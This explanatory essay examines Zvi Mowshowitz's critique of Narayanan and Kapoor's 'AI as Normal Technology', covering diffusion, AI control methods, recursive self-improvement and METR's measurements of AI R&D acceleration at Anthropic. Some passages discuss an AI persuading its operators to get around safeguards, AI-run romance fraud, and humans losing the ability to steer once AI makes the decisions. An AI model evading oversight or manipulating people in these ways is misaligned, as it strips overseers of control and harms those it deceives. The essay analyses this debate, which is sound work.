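# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of "AI as Normal Technology"

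## What does "AI as Normal Technology" claim, and who is arguing about it?

*AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a PhD candidate there. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it on 15 April 2025. It argues that artificial intelligence is a tool that people can keep under control and whose effects will spread through society over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this view, the normal technology thesis, as an alternative to the expectation of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, takes that expectation seriously. He thinks people who picture the future as today's world plus clever software leave out the most important part.

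### The people

Before the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor were best known for *AI Snake Oil*, a book about AI products that don't do what their sellers promise, and the British magazine Prospect introduced them as the book's authors. That reputation is a little misleading here, because their essay compares AI to electricity in its second sentence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) complain that only in Silicon Valley could anyone take that comparison for scepticism.

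Zvi Mowshowitz covers AI news at great length. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, welcomed him for a ninth appearance as a "fellow AI obsessive" in *Is o3 AGI?*, an episode about a model OpenAI had just released. Mowshowitz's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do) is less extreme than one might guess. In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he picked 2031 and asked readers to treat it as a loose estimate.

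Mowshowitz also does not think new technology spreads through the economy overnight. In the same post, he dismissed a prediction that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers with robots before 2030, because technology does not spread that fast. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had forecast that AI would soon write 90% of all code. Mowshowitz blamed the failure of that forecast more on misjudging adoption than on misjudging the models' abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with him on these points. But he said his point about Amazon holds unless superintelligence arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor attach no such condition, and much of the dispute is about whether they need one.

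In another interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Mowshowitz said that some people mistake the current stage of AI self-improvement for the end game because they don't believe in the real end game. They expect that "the future will look like the past" with a layer of intelligence behind everything. He was describing a family of views and named nobody. His September 2025 post likewise criticizes the AI critic Gary Marcus and White House officials, not Narayanan and Kapoor. It therefore takes some care to tell which of his arguments apply to their essay and which apply to cruder, related positions.

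### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor use the word "normal" in three ways: to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future, and to prescribe how people should treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal, so a technology can be normal and still transform the world. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, an autonomous entity with a future of its own. They also reject technological determinism, the idea that a technology's internal logic determines its effects on society.

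The same evidence can affect the description, the prediction and the prescription differently. Someone could accept the description of AI as of April 2025 but doubt the prediction for 2030. The prescription is harder still to justify, because a policy has to cope with unlikely outcomes as well as the most likely one. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on it, so a reader cannot tell how likely they think they are to be wrong.

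Many readers took "normal" to mean "nothing much will happen", and the authors spent part of the guide correcting this. They say that normal means neither mundane nor predictable. AI companions surprised most observers, as did so-called "AI psychosis", in which a flattering chatbot feeds a user's delusions, while the widely forecast wave of AI election manipulation had not happened. They think technical progress is easier to forecast than social effects. They cite an opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. His 2021 predictions were very accurate about the technology but, as he has conceded, mostly wrong about its social effects. They add that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the title, but it would not have conveyed what they were arguing against.

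### From a new model to a changed profession

"AI as Normal Technology" treats the causal chain behind the word "normal" as its real thesis. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars write about work they admire, explains the steps in that chain using the example of a legal research tool.

The process begins with invention, when a company trains a better large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. This doesn't yet change the practice of law. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows very little about whether it can do a lawyer's job, since the exam rewards recall of subject matter, which language models are good at. Sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers and is easy to test, but automating the preparation of filings, which requires judgement on which good lawyers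 differ, would change the profession far more.

The next step is innovation, which here means building a product. Even if a model is general, someone has to turn it into, for example, a research tool that lawyers can use. "AI as Normal Technology" compares this to social media feeds, which run on machine learning but still need about a million lines of ordinary code around it.

The next step is adoption, in which a lawyer or a firm decides to use the tool and learns when to trust it. A tool can be available without people adopting it. The authors note in the guide that OpenAI had offered its slower "thinking" models for nearly a year, but hardly anyone used them until GPT-5 began switching to them automatically.

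The last stage is adaptation, in which institutions reorganize around the technology. Narayanan separates it from early adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck on the same work. With the research tool, firms might rethink how they bill clients and train juniors, and courts might write rules for filings that lawyers prepare with AI. No firm could do all of that alone. The paper's historical model is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little by putting it into factories designed for another source of power. The gains came once they redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

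Narayanan and Kapoor see speed limits at each of these stages, and they think both the benefits and the dangers of AI arise when people put a system to use, rather than when it is developed. So the pace of invention matters less to them than to nearly everyone else in the debate. When GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025 and interest in their essay surged, they told their new supporters that they might have misunderstood the thesis, because neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against it.

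That position is coherent, but it means a large class of AI news can no longer count against them. As an alternative source of evidence, they want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for evaluating AI agents, into an early warning system for when agents become capable enough to transform a given field. They write that crossing such thresholds would put their claims about non-technical barriers under much more acute stress.

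In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor extended their argument in a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*. People were then arguing over whether OpenAI's o3 was already AGI, as the economist Tyler Cowen had said. The follow-up argues that crossing a capability threshold doesn't bring sudden effects, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. The April essay gives one of the reasons. AGI is often defined as a system that can perform all economically valuable tasks, but the list of those tasks changes as machines take them over, because the price of an automated task tends to fall and people move to work that machines don't yet do.

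This argument works well against the idea that the economy will suddenly transform on a particular date. It is weaker against the concern that AGI could take over AI research, because that effect would begin inside the lab, before any customers had to adopt the system.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" has muddled the question of why people would stay in charge of AI systems if those systems keep getting better. They doubt that anyone can rank species on a single scale of intelligence, and they think that power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters in any case. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In a sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people without technology.

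Capability is what a system can do when someone tests it, while power also depends on access and permission. The legal model could draft contracts better than any partner in the firm and still have little power if it could not sign anything, move money or send an email without approval.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes the worry about superintelligence as a fear that growing capability will give AI systems growing power, and that this will end in a loss of human control. The paper accepts that capability is likely to increase indefinitely, which is a larger concession than its title suggests, but it proposes to stop capability from turning into power. Its opponents doubt that anyone can do this with a sufficiently capable system, so they focus on alignment, which means making sure that even a very powerful AI would not act against human interests.

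Whether the plan works depends on how AI systems gain power. People can refuse to grant it, though they will often have good commercial reasons not to refuse. A system that could talk or hack its way to access would not need their permission. "AI as Normal Technology" openly relies on the claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI to help them, which would make control much more tractable. It also argues that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is incoherent.

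### Who does what

The second part of the essay describes a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, in which a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think people focus too much on two extreme forms of control: leaving safety to the AI's own alignment, or having a person approve every action. In the second case, the person ends up approving actions without properly checking them, or the firm loses to a less careful rival. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the many methods in between. Auditors can examine a system before and during its use, and monitors can alert a human when its behaviour drifts. Engineers can add circuit breakers that halt operations at a set limit, and can apply "least privilege", the rule in computer security that a program gets only the access its task requires.

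Much of the remaining human work would be specification, or saying exactly what one wants, which is surprisingly hard, as anyone who has outsourced a software project knows. "AI as Normal Technology" also borrows an example from the scholar Karen Levy. Truck drivers inspect their vehicles, keep food cold, secure loads, make repairs and deal with customers and paperwork, and most of this is harder to automate than motorway driving. The paper adds that work has changed this thoroughly before, when factory jobs shifted from manual labour to programming and monitoring machines.

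"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that companies will keep AI under control mainly because of market pressure, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. This seems right for an AI that botches its owner's orders. It is less convincing when the harm falls on somebody else, and for those cases the paper itself turns to regulation, citing the meatpacking, mining and steamboat industries, where companies cut corners on safety and other people were harmed. The paper leaves military AI out of its analysis.

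### A worldview, with a horizon

Near the start of "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor say that they aim to state a worldview rather than defend a proposition, and that they have not answered counterarguments point by point because doing so would have made the essay several times longer. A critic who finds a well-known argument about superintelligence missing is therefore right about the text, but has not yet shown that the view is wrong. However, Narayanan and Kapoor also give policy advice, which needs to hold up against the arguments they left out. They warn that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, and they recommend resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

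"AI as Normal Technology" also limits how far ahead it forecasts. It does not claim that progress stops at the world it describes, but says "We do not know" what comes after. It argues that someone at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. The paper considers this limit justified because it rejects "fast takeoff", a jump from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger within months or a few years. If it is wrong about takeoff, the future it leaves out could arrive soon after the world it describes.

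In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. It is, if it means only that inventions need time and institutions to have effects. Their critics mostly dispute stronger claims. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, disputes six theses, including that there are strict speed limits to AI progress and that control without alignment is enough to contain the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a reader can coherently agree with their economic argument and reject the one about safety.

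### How the exchange has gone

- **15 April 2025.** Narayanan and Kapoor publish the essay, in the same month that *AI 2027* appears.
- **May 2025.** They publish *AGI is not a milestone*.
- **9 September 2025.** Mowshowitz posts his defence of the view that AGI may be only years away.
- **September 2025.** Narayanan and Kapoor publish the guide, reply in it to Alexander's critique, and rename their newsletter, until then also called *AI Snake Oil*, after the essay. They announce a book, which they plan to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027.
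- **May 2026.** The journalist Derek Thompson writes that the most urgent arguments about AI policy are at bottom arguments about whether AI is normal. Cars changed the world, he remarks, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses.
- **June 2026.** Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, the renamed newsletter, still has a tagline that sets "transformative but normal technology" against superintelligence.

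Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have answered Mowshowitz by name. They single out Alexander among their critics in the guide, but decline to reply to him point by point because they think the two sides would talk past each other. They would prefer to hold moderated conversations. Their statements that bear on Mowshowitz's objections are addressed to Alexander or to critics in general.

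## Does the thesis assume superhuman AI away?

Mowshowitz answered Narayanan and Kapoor twice in *AI #115* (2025), his weekly news roundup for 8 May. Both answers are short sections among dozens of items on other subjects. "A Good Conversation" responds to *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), in which Narayanan and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra talked through their disagreement for the magazine Asterisk. Mowshowitz starts the other section, "Overcoming Diffusion Arguments Is a Slow Process Without a Clear Threshold Effect", with a sigh and advises most readers to skip it. He is almost certainly responding to *AGI is not a milestone*, since he describes a paper that asks whether o3 is AGI and denies that AGI has a sharp threshold.

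In these passages, Mowshowitz is responding to the follow-up and the conversation, not the April essay. Readers have to combine the two passages to work out whether he thinks the normal technology thesis leaves out superhuman AI.

### The charge

Mowshowitz takes AGI to mean AI that can do roughly all the digital and cognitive things people can do. He accepts that AGI, unlike a nuclear bomb, has no bright line separating it from what came before. He thinks people chose this definition because any AI that meets it is obviously past the point where everything changes. He asks why AGI would still "fail badly at many real-world tasks", as the paper expects. He thinks the authors expect this because they "don't actually feel the AGI". An AI that failed badly at many real tasks would not be what he means by AGI.

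Mowshowitz gives the example of a person who loses her job. If an ordinary tool automates her work, she can move to other work. But if her replacement can adapt better than she can, it can take her next job too, as soon as she finds it. This challenges an argument in the April essay, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep moving to tasks that machines don't yet do. That has worked for two centuries because machines were much slower than people at adapting to new work.

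Laid out step by step, the charge goes like this:

1. AGI can learn any cognitive work that a person can learn.
2. People have coped with automation by moving to work that machines could not do.
3. AGI closes that exit, at least for work done at a screen.
4. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance about AGI needs the exit to stay open, or needs AGI to keep failing at real tasks.
5. Therefore they are reassuring people about something weaker than AGI.

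The fourth step is the weak one. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on slow adoption, which doesn't require the AI to fail at anything. A hospital could take ten years to adopt a system that was better than its doctors from the first day. Mowshowitz also attacks this separate argument, but showing that AGI would be very good at its job doesn't refute it.

Telling the other side that they don't feel it also diagnoses them rather than rebutting their argument. Other critics do the same. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a later response on the forum LessWrong, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, including the response's own author. That may explain its popularity, but the essay could still be correct.

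The better of the two sections covers the Asterisk conversation and is about control. As Mowshowitz reads him, Narayanan said that AI could not systematically succeed at running companies, because it would be competing with companies run by similar AI. Mowshowitz replies that this only shows an AI can't beat copies of itself. He is worried about exactly this situation, in which every firm has to hand itself over to AI or lose. He then reports that Narayanan agreed people are heading for universal deference to AI models but doubted that this is a safety risk.

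Mowshowitz also objects to the idea that people needn't worry yet about a world they can't picture. A version of this idea appears in the April essay's comparison with the dawn of the Industrial Revolution. He answers that people then could watch the results and steer afterwards, but that with AI they probably can't, because by then the AI will be making the decisions. Narayanan wants definitive evidence of specific problems before anyone gains the ability to pause or restrict AI development, and Mowshowitz similarly thinks this evidence would arrive a year or two too late.

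He adds that people before industrialization could plan for it, and cites the US Constitution as a system built to adapt to changes whose details its designers didn't know. This example helps his opponents about as much as it helps him, because building institutions that can absorb surprises is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. His point about steering is much stronger, because resilience is little use to people who can no longer change course.

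### Argued, assumed or irrelevant

Narayanan and Kapoor could be arguing that superintelligence won't come, assuming that it won't, or claiming that their conclusions hold even if it does.

Mowshowitz's criticism of the follow-up paper fits the accusation that the thesis assumes superhuman AI away. He says the paper, which has AGI in its title, accepts AGI in name but then describes something less capable.

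Mowshowitz's complaint about the conversation is different. By his account, Narayanan accepts universal deference to AI and thinks things could still be fine, which Mowshowitz considers plainly wrong. Someone who accepts that much deference has not assumed powerful AI away, so it would be unfair to treat Mowshowitz's line about not feeling the AGI as a verdict on everything Narayanan has said.

Mowshowitz made this accusation more fully that same spring, against the writer Luke Drago. Drago had argued that AGI would let the powerful stop depending on workers, and had proposed spreading AI to ordinary people as part of the remedy. Mowshowitz objected that this remedy suits a world with just enough AI to automate the jobs, where AIs still follow orders and people still do the thinking, but fails once superintelligence arrives. One could make the same objection to the world in the second part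 of the April essay, where AI is far more advanced than in 2025 and people spend their working days controlling it. But Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons for stopping there, so the strength of the accusation depends on how weak those reasons are.

### The case against superintelligence

The AI Futures Project sums up the essay's position as the view that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". "Meaningless" is fair, since Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive it, but they expect AI capabilities to increase indefinitely, so "impossible" goes too far.

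"AI as Normal Technology" is probably right that intelligence has no single scale, but this does little to answer Mowshowitz, who defines AGI by a list of tasks instead. If a system beat the best people at every task on that list, the lack of an agreed unit of intelligence would be little reassurance.

The more serious argument is about what to compare AI with. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI, because people have a special ability to use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. Suppose an AI working alone scores A on some task, and a person using the same AI scores T. T will rarely be much lower than A, since the person can always copy the AI's answer. So the statement that AI doesn't outperform people with AI is close to a truism. The person is more than a formality only if they add enough to make T noticeably higher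 than A.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a person working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to speed, which they consider the important human limitation, but they think speed matters in few other areas. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and people stay in charge of the whole system.

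The claim that human slowness rarely matters seems too hasty, because speed also allows thoroughness, which helps even in tasks without a deadline. Even with a month to prepare a case, a lawyer who could read every relevant judgment ever written would have an advantage over one who couldn't. Elsewhere in *AI #115*, Mowshowitz discusses GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken. One benchmark put the best AI of the time very slightly behind human professionals. He concludes that an AI can put an amount of effort into any problem that no sane person would, at a remarkably low price, and that the results look like magic. He wasn't writing about the normal technology thesis there, but his point is a good answer to the claim about slowness.

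Narayanan and Kapoor also reject fast takeoff near the start of the essay, but their support for this comes later and is fairly modest. They point out that AI researchers have a history of crowding around popular ideas, and that the field neglected neural networks for decades. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers. They also recall that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped ten men could make significant progress in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor compare progress in AI to climbing a mountain and finding more of it behind each apparent summit.

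These arguments are good reasons to be wary of claiming that only one step remains before AGI. But they bear on when AGI will come, and past mistakes about how close it was are no evidence that it is impossible. AI that improves AI matters most for takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that unbounded speedups in methods may be possible, but judge a gradual increase in automation "more likely".

Here the accusation of assuming the problem away does stick, I'd say more firmly than it does to anything about intelligence scales.

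 "More likely" is a probability, and a few pages earlier the same judgement serves as a settled premise for not looking any further ahead.

### Two predictions

Unlike most people in this debate, Narayanan and Kapoor name tasks on which they could turn out to be wrong: forecasting and persuasion. They think human performance in many areas is already near the limit set by "irreducible error", meaning error that comes from chance and that no amount of intelligence can remove. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

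The persuasion prediction matters more for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that control becomes much easier if superhuman persuasion is an unfounded concern. An AI that can persuade its operators doesn't need to break through the other safeguards.

The condition about self-interest matters a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize an earlier set of tests, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, because some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, while others could lose only a £20 bonus that went to charity. They point out that people often give to charity voluntarily, so these tests don't show that an AI could get someone to do something dangerous.

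The condition also makes the prediction narrower than the reason behind it. If trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, AI should not be able to do much better than them with harmless requests either. If an AI raised far more for charity than professional fundraisers could, that would undermine the argument from irreducible error without contradicting the prediction. Someone could still claim that the limit is lower for harmful requests, but that would need a separate argument.

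Romance fraud fits the prediction better, because its victims act against their own interest. Mowshowitz considers fake dating profiles an old problem, but he says an AI can now write the messages and play whatever personality the victim seems to want, which previously took a human for each victim. An AI only as good as an average con artist would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and could still do enormous damage. They also leave open how much to allow for human limitations such as impatience. If they allow a lot, an AI could outperform humans by never getting tired without contradicting the prediction, and the people it persuaded would still be harmed.

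The forecasting prediction is harder to judge. Forecasts are often graded by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the most anyone can know about an election is that one candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and scores 0.21 on average, while a slightly worse one says 0.6 and averages 0.22. Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind cases like this, where nearly all of the error is luck and even a perfect AI would barely beat a decent human.

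But the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. An AI that had read every local poll and newspaper might reasonably say 90% in some races and 10% in others, and if those numbers were accurate, its average score would be 0.09. Better information therefore lowers the floor. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that trained people are already near it, but they offer no measurements to support this.

In *AI #133* (2025), Mowshowitz describes an experiment related to this question. Benjamin Manning and John Horton built AI agents, tuned them on people's choices in one strategic game, and had them predict choices in new ones. They sampled 1,500 games from a set of more than 800,000 and had three people play each. The tuned agents predicted the human choices about twice as well as game theory's standard solutions did, and three times as well as an AI model without the tuning. Mowshowitz enjoyed the paper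 but thought toy games were too far removed from anything one would want to know. The comparison also didn't include trained human forecasters, whom Narayanan and Kapoor expect to do well against AI. A proper test would ask AI systems and teams of such forecasters the same questions about real events before anyone knew the answers.

In the same post, Mowshowitz approvingly quotes the economist Arnold Kling's rule that once a computer's skill is within the range of a competent human, one more iteration will take it past that range. The rule implies that AI skill will not level off near human level.

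### Dates, and the missing middle

None of this requires AGI to be close. In *AI #133*, from September 2025, Mowshowitz noted that the spread of dates on the prediction market Manifold matched his own median of 2031. A few months earlier, the estimate for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved from 2030 to July 2034. He thought 2034 was not a crazy date, but the move looked like an overreaction if disappointment with o3 had caused it.

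Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in such numbers. They cite another Metaculus question, on which forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defines parity by exam questions in maths, physics and computer science, so they think it reveals very little about whether AI will replace professionals.

Mowshowitz's argument about policy doesn't depend on who is right about this. When Gary Marcus clarified in September 2025 that he expected AGI in roughly 8 to 15 years, Mowshowitz called the estimate highly reasonable and was amazed that anyone could find it reassuring. He wrote that AGI that soon would justify large sacrifices to prepare for it. He also agreed with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the exact date matters little for most decisions, but that a big change in the chance of upheaval within a few years matters a lot.

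This is more awkward for the normal technology thesis than an argument over 2027 would be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. If Marcus's dates are right, AGI would arrive during that process, while firms were still reorganizing around earlier models. A policy meant to last for decades would then have to work in a world with AGI, whether or not its designers had planned for it.

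Mowshowitz has a median date of 2031 and accepts that adoption will take time, but his position is not a compromise between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what AGI is, and moving the date to 2040 would not resolve that. They see AGI as one more invention that firms and governments have to learn to use. Mowshowitz thinks of it as something that can do the learning itself, and can then do the job of whoever was supposed to be in charge of it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find, and remark on how hard it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

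Evidence might do more to resolve the disagreement than a compromise on dates. Mowshowitz found the Asterisk conversation frustrating, but he praised Narayanan for being willing to say what would change his mind about how fast AI spreads.

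## What if AI automates AI research?

AI companies want AI to do their research for them. If that works, each new system will help to build its successor, and the successors may arrive faster and faster. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. One round of it goes like this:

1. A company has its current model write code, run experiments and analyse the results.
2. The research takes less time, so the next model arrives sooner than it otherwise would have.
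3. The next model is a better researcher than the current one.
4. The company hands the research to the next model, and the following round takes less time again.

Riley Harris describes much the same process in a summary of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a sceptical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad.

The last step is uncertain because research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first round takes 12 months and each new model doubles the speed of research. If every improvement takes the same amount of work, the rounds last 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and all of them together take less than two years. If every improvement takes twice as much work as the last, each round lasts 12 months and nothing speeds up. If it takes three times as much, the rounds get longer. So the loop is explosive only if the speed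 of research grows faster than its difficulty. In some economic models it does, and many years of progress at the current rate happen in months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

Mowshowitz accepts that the loop of AI improving AI has to stop somewhere. In an early 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Zvi's Mic Works!*, he said that physics limits intelligence, but that pointing this out is like remarking in ancient Athens that there is only so much technology to invent. An Athenian who said so would have been right, but would have learned nothing useful about the next two thousand years.

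### The complaint

Labenz asked Mowshowitz in that interview whether the loop had already passed the point of no return. Mowshowitz said it was at the beginning of the "middle game". He said that people at the labs had stopped writing the code and that the cycles were getting faster. But he did not yet see people losing control of the process, and the world outside the labs had not transformed.

The loop also strengthens Mowshowitz's May 2025 complaint that the evidence Narayanan wants would come a year or two too late. If each round of AI research takes less time than the last, AI advances further in each year that a danger goes unnoticed, whereas with steady progress it would advance by the same amount each year.

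Scott Alexander, though, makes this complaint against the normal technology thesis more directly than Mowshowitz does. Alexander was surprised that the essay barely mentions recursive self-improvement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could have been much more explicit about it, then explain why they consider it less important than he does.

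### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI cannot remove the main obstacles to powerful AI by improving its own design, because those obstacles lie outside it. They apply this to building AI as well as deploying it, and say their thesis holds even if AI does start to improve itself. In September 2025, they also thought that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that RSI involved more unsolved research problems than they had realized. They acknowledge in a less confident footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves RSI.

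Narayanan had explained one of these outside limits that spring, in his conversation with Ajeya Cotra for Asterisk. An AI that books travel has to deal with real customers and airlines before it can learn from its failures. This takes time, and few people want it to practise on them. Cotra suggested that engineers would have to write code by hand for the unusual cases. Narayanan corrected her, saying that an AI can learn to handle them, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organizations, and that this imposes the speed limit.

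This is a good argument about travel agents but a weaker one about AI research, because an AI lab is a real organization that is very willing to let AI practise on its real tasks. Narayanan himself gave a reason to expect this difference when he told Cotra that the consequences of errors explain much of where AI agents work and where they don't. He said tools for writing research reports were more useful than shopping agents because they didn't take costly actions in the world. Most failed machine learning experiments waste only some computing time, so the speed limit is likely to be loosest in the AI industry, the one place where the loop would run.

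That leaves the limits on building AI, such as the supply of chips and the need for data from physical experiments. These limits are real, but being outside the system doesn't mean they slow progress much. How much they do is an empirical question.

### Which wait matters?

Cotra told Narayanan her greatest fear was that companies might use AI almost exclusively to speed up research towards superintelligence, so that its effects on everyone else came late and all at once. She thought there was a good chance of this happening within a few years, too quickly for governments to respond. Narayanan agreed that they had found a key disagreement. He said slow takeoff was core to his thinking, but he also predicted that the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies".

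An example with invented numbers helps show why neither side convinced the other. Suppose an advanced AI system takes 4 years to develop and society takes another 20 to adopt it, for a total of 24 years. If AI makes the research ten times faster, development takes 0.4 years, but adoption still takes 20, so the total is 20.4. The tenfold acceleration shortens the whole process by only 15%, so anyone interested in when AI will have transformed the economy can reasonably consider it unimportant.

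But the wait for the system itself has fallen from 4 years to about 5 months. If a government started today and needed 2 years to pass a law on such systems, the law would arrive 1.6 years after the system, rather than 2 years before it as it would have without the acceleration.

Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. Cotra explained the difference using the distinction in logic between a claim about *every* case and a claim that *some* case exists. Replacing every job with AI takes a long time because it isn't complete until the most cautious hospitals and law firms adopt it. Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear. Those require only one user, and the first user of a new AI system is normally the company that built it.

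The 20.4-year figure is therefore reassuring only about harms that require wide adoption. The example also relies on the assumption that better AI does not speed up adoption, which Mowshowitz would not accept.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

When Cotra and Narayanan talked, nobody outside the labs had good measurements of the loop. By late 2026 there was some evidence from METR, whose staff (equivalent to about two and a half full-time people) worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

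METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate comes largely from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

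The feedback loop depends as much on the cause of the acceleration as on its size. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

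Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Much of what the evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together.

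Anthropic's own statements also supported this. In its public risk report in August, the company described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

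Brinsa notes that Dario Amodei had already named the speed-up as his first concern in September. His worry was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work on their own successors, and he urged AI companies to move more slowly. The head of an AI company has an incentive to make its models sound powerful, but less of an incentive to ask everyone to build them more slowly.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) treated METR's findings as confirmation of what had been obvious for a while. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full RSI perhaps less than a year away, and that progress was several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He added that this might not happen, because the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or the labs could stop.

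"Naive" is the right word for the extrapolation. METR has good evidence that AI speeds up AI development, which covers the first two steps of the loop. The explosive version also needs the acceleration to keep growing, and one doubling can't establish that. Narayanan and Kapoor make the relevant point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work *k* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

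1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

If AI does half of the work a hundred times faster, the whole job goes 1.98 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could only bring that to 2. A doubling could therefore be an early point on a steep curve, or it could be close to the most that half-automated research can achieve. Which is closer to the truth depends on whether AI can take over the other half. The match with METR's figure is only suggestive, because benchmark scores are not the same as finished work.

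### Tasks with answers and tasks without

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then have an AI attempt the same tasks. The AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 10 hours, however long the AI takes. The AI fails at half of the tasks of that length, so a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that anyone can rely on it for a day's work.

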